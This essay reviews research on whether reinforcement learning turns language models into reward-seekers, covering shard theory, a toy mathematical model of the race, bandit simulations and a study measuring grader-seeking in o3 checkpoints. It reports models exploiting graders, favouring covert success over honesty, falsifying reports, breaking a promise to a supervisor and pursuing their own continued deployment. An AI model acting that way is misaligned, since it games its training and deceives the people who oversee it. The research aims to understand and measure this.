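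They also use different definitions. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The post *Physics of RL* uses a looser definition and calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward, for whatever purpose, and acts on that reasoning. A model could easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

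### The case for persistence

Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, its network was probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they occurred and contributed to the action. Turner asks why we should expect a robot working in a blue room to start out thinking about reward any more than about blue walls.

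This is undersampling applied to motives, which training can't reinforce if the policy rarely acts on them. Suppose a strong chess program were rewarded only for marching its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. The program avoids even the positions that lead up to such a move, so it would almost never collect the reward, and training would have little to reinforce. Successful habits can also make exploration rarer. A boat-racing program that happens to score points by circling in a lagoon circles more often, and so reaches the finish line less often.

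Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain learners find the best policy. If such theorems applied to people, he argues, learning would eventually force anyone to travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, but real agents do not try everything. For softmax policy gradient, this objection is more about how long learning takes than about the final result. With exact gradients and separate logits, a challenger with an initial probability of one in a million and a reward advantage of 0.05 does overtake the established policy, but only after about ten million units of time.

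Another part of his case requires an agent with foresight. An agent that already cares about clearing trash could predict that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button, and that it would then clear less trash. It would therefore leave the button alone, deliberately keeping the challenger rare, which none of the bandit models allow for. But foresight can also lead an agent to seek reward while keeping its old goals, if it expects that scoring well in training will protect those goals from retraining.

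Shard theory, a research programme that Turner began with Quintin Pope, turns these ideas into a general account of learned values. It describes an agent as a set of "shards", influences on its decisions that past reward created and that particular situations activate. Its proponents expect the final set of shards to depend heavily on the order of early experiences under almost all current reinforcement-learning methods. For example, a greedy learner that starts with very low estimates of everything may find one rewarded route and repeat it forever. That learner gets stuck because its estimates are wrong, so for policy gradients the safer claim is that early experience can determine behaviour for a very long time.

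### The case for replacement

Those who expect reward-seeking to displace learned heuristics reply that training favours whatever scores highest, and reward-seeking aims at the highest score. Turner answers that the same argument would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for reproductive success, produced creatures that mainly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

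His answer works best for a narrow set of tasks. A model that also writes programs and sonnets cannot score well by approaching red things, and as tasks are added, fewer simple features coincide with reward in all of them. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives, could score as well as any general motive. The gap in reward would then be zero, and reward alone would not cause training to replace the collection.

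A second reply is that a system capable of inventing new strategies must have tried many unusual ones, so it would probably have come across reward-seeking too. Those who expect learned heuristics to persist respond that a competent agent explores selectively, because most of what it could try is useless or dangerous. The question of how often reward-seeking is tried at first looks different for language models, because their pretraining text discusses graders, tests and rewards at length, and a model can therefore produce reasoning about them before any reinforcement. Turner notes that starting from a pretrained model changes the initial computations in ways he had not yet analysed.

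The strongest reason to expect reward-seeking to displace learned heuristics is its generality. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts because it gets reinforced in more circumstances. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 tasks, with a separate heuristic for each, and seeks reward in 1% of its attempts at every task. It then practises reward-seeking about as often as any one heuristic. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum may reinforce reward-based thinking from many tasks at once while reinforcing each task-specific structure only narrowly.

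Reward-seeking benefits from practice pooled across tasks only if an update on one task carries over to the others. Other skills also generalise. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which helps on many tasks and involves no thought of reward. If reward-seeking is competing with broadly useful skills rather than a separate trick for each task, it loses much of its advantage.

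Generality may also favour a motive other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research uses the term fitness-seeking for reward-seeking and related motives, in which a model pursues influence over the deployed model's behaviour or something that leads closely to that influence. One fitness-seeker might pursue reward for the whole episode, another the return credited to its current action, and a third its own continued deployment, even if that means less reward. When a model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, the first two behave identically, so training cannot select between them.

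### A model of the race

*Physics of RL* turns the dispute into a small mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, with reward-seeking or without it. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking, a the average reward when the model seeks reward, and b the average reward when it relies on its local heuristics. The overall average is

R = pa + (1 − p)b.

The post calls a and b the reward-seeking skill and the local skill, and a − b the skill gap. Both skills improve with use and can reach the same perfect score. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of its own hidden number, so p = σ(z), a = σ(x) and b = σ(y), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Gradient ascent on R, with a separate learning speed for each hidden number, gives equations that fit this description:

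- dz/dt = α_z × p(1 − p)(a − b)
- dx/dt = α_x × p × a(1 − a)
- dy/dt = α_y × (1 − p) × b(1 − b)

The first equation is the same as the bandit's, except that the gap now changes over time. In the other two, which describe practice, the factors p and 1 − p mean that a skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. This gives the incumbent a second advantage besides its larger share of the updates. The post calls the speeds α_x and α_y "learnabilities".

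According to *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can displace a learned heuristic on a single task in two ways. It can start with higher skill, provided the heuristic does not improve too fast, or it can start with equal skill and learn quickly enough to pull ahead despite being rare. The second route resembles the recovery of honest answers in the checker experiments.

With several tasks, part of each update on one task carries over to the others. If all N tasks are alike and a fraction c of every update transfers, the tendency to seek reward, the skill of seeking it, and the local skill each change 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast, where c can differ among the three. Adding tasks therefore has the same effect as changing the relative speeds on a single task.

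The running example shows how much depends on this. The calculation below uses the equations above and is not a result from the post. Reward-seeking starts at 1% with a skill of 85%, the heuristic has a skill of 80%, and all three speeds are 1. "Full transfer" means c = 1.

| What can change | Result |
|---|---|
| Only p; the skills stay at 85% and 80% | Reward-seeking overtakes after about 2,160 units |
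| Skills improve; nothing transfers | The heuristic catches up after about 2.5 units and stays ahead |
| Skills improve; full transfer of the tendency only | Reward-seeking wins with more than roughly 1,700 tasks |
| Skills improve; full transfer of the tendency and its skill | 100 tasks are enough |
| Skills improve; full transfer of everything | The heuristic stays ahead, however many tasks |

If skills are fixed, reward-seeking eventually replaces the heuristic. This takes twice the bandit's 1,082 units because one hidden number replaces two logits. If the heuristic can improve, it closes the gap of five percentage points almost at once, because it gets 99% of the practice. By then, the share of attempts that use reward-seeking has barely moved from 1%, and it never recovers. This is not lock-in on a worse option, because the heuristic has become the better one.

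The third row assumes that the tendency to seek reward spreads to every other task, while neither skill does. If a tenth of each update on that tendency carries over, the number of tasks rises to about 17,000. If the tendency instead transfers fully and both skills improve a hundred times more slowly, the number falls to about 17. In the fourth row, transfer also makes the reward-seeking skill improve 100 times as fast. This cancels the 99-to-1 difference in how often the two skills are practiced, so the heuristic never catches up.

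The last row shows that task diversity helps reward-seeking because reward-seeking is assumed to transfer better than the heuristics. If the heuristics' skill transfers as well as everything else, extra tasks multiply all three speeds equally, so the outcome is the same but comes sooner.

*Physics of RL* reports that the number of tasks needed rises as the initial share of reward-seeking falls, in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The equations above show the same pattern. In the third row, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% raises the number of tasks needed to about 18,000. The post also simulates tasks that differ in difficulty and similarity, and again finds that reward-seeking increases with diversity, assuming that it brings higher skill on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

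The post does not claim that its model is realistic. Its list of doubtful assumptions includes that attempts fall into two kinds and that the two skills are separate. Someone who seeks reward by writing a working program still has to know how to program, so practice without reward-seeking should also improve reward-seeking attempts. The post's suggested correction lets the reward-seeking skill benefit from this practice but not the reverse, which makes reward-seeking easier to reach. The post's model also omits factors that work against reward-seeking. Reasoning about a grader uses up tokens, and some training penalises long answers. An AI model can also misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes cases in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards following every instruction.

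### When the motives earn the same reward

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers the case where reward-seeking brings no advantage in training. It uses an ordinary softmax bandit whose options are patterns of thought. One pattern usually fails at the task. The other two, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned, complete it equally often in training, but only the aligned one also completes it in new situations.

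With exact gradients, the more common of the two successful patterns grows relative to the other as long as the failing pattern has some probability. If heuristics start out common and reward-seeking starts out rare, the gap between them would therefore widen. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different initial mixtures looked the same throughout training and diverged only in the new situation. When updates use small samples, chance can determine which successful pattern grows, particularly if the two start out nearly equal.

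A real gap in reward changes the long-run result. Geodesic also models a task that the system can solve honestly 80% of the time, while a hack that exploits the grading works every time. If hacking starts out rare, the system learns the honest solution first. The hack begins to gain on the honest solution once it is about twice as common as failure, according to the threshold for a bad third option. Training with exact gradients still ends at the hack if it continues long enough, but a good starting point can protect the honest solution for a whole training run.

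Removing the gap in reward would therefore do more than only making reward-seeking rarer. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting as a possible way to do this. The developer tells the model during training that the instructions intend it to score as highly as possible, so a model trying to follow instructions can score nearly as well as one trying to please the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* expects this to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not to stop it. It argues that no reward can teach a model not to pursue reward, and that whenever a model notices a conflict between the rewarded behaviour and the intended one, training reinforces choosing the rewarded one. This argument applies only to conflicts that the model notices and judges correctly, and it implies no pressure either way where the two behaviours coincide.

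### Measuring reward-seeking in trained models

Models sometimes reason about their graders without special prompting. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about oversight in some scenarios by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure of motive, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention a belief that doesn't influence its actions.

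Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the belief and measured the behaviour. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. In one set, the automatic grader prefers a feature f, such as a compact Python construction called a list comprehension, while another authority prefers the opposite, an ordinary for-loop. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The other authority could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Their measure is

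grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 50 points. A fixed habit of using comprehensions raises both rates equally, so it does not change the gap. Setting the grader against another authority also helps rule out that the model assumes everyone wants what the grader wants.

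Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from early checkpoints to late ones. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

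Other evaluations tested honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its task without that tool. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The documents had taught the model either that the grader rewarded honest failure or that it rewarded covert success. The early checkpoint behaved much the same with either belief, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on which one it held.

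To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models with known training. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders had an average grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Redwood had also trained a version of Kimi K2.5 to exploit graders, but judged that it had absorbed the habit less strongly, and its grader gap changed far less. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

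These tests are coarse. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that each test gives a single yes-or-no answer, and that the team never broadly compared models before and after the document training to look for side effects. The results also cannot distinguish a model that pursues its grader's approval as an end in itself from one that does so to protect another goal. In the second case, the old goal would remain and reward-seeking would serve it.

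The rising gap is evidence that reward-seeking was present and became more influential during one training run, but it does not show that learned heuristics lost their influence. The coding styles were chosen to be neutral, so there is no reason to think that earlier rewards had built strong habits in favour of either. The 86-point gap means that a habit that ignores the grader can explain at most 14% of that model's choices, but overriding a weak preference about loops is much easier than overriding a method that has solved thousands of problems. The o3 run had no safety training, so honesty was not an established habit there either.

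One example comes closer to testing reward-seeking against an established habit. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. Following such a simple instruction must have earned reward many times before, but the checkpoint reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

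Learned heuristics may be more likely to persist on harder tasks. The Apollo researchers found that models often failed to recall the invented facts about graders during evaluations, although they could state them when asked. The researchers suspect that on difficult or long tasks a model would "lock in" on the work and never stop to consider those facts. Persistent heuristics would produce this failure to recall the facts, but so would weak learning of them.

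EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also offers some evidence about transfer, the condition on which the mathematical model depends most. It describes a test environment of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. In experiments with worked examples, they found that the GPT-OSS models generalise it much more readily. If reward-seeking varies in the same way, the number of tasks it needs could differ greatly between model families. But hacking is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model can hack by following a heuristic, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward.

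*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that would test displacement more directly. Researchers would build a set of tasks on which reasoning about reward is known to help, use worked examples to make that reasoning common enough for training to reinforce, and train the model on each task separately. They would measure how far the tendency to reason about reward and the skills learned on each task transfer to the other tasks. Then they would train on growing sets of tasks to see whether having more tasks lets reward-seeking take over when it starts out rarer.
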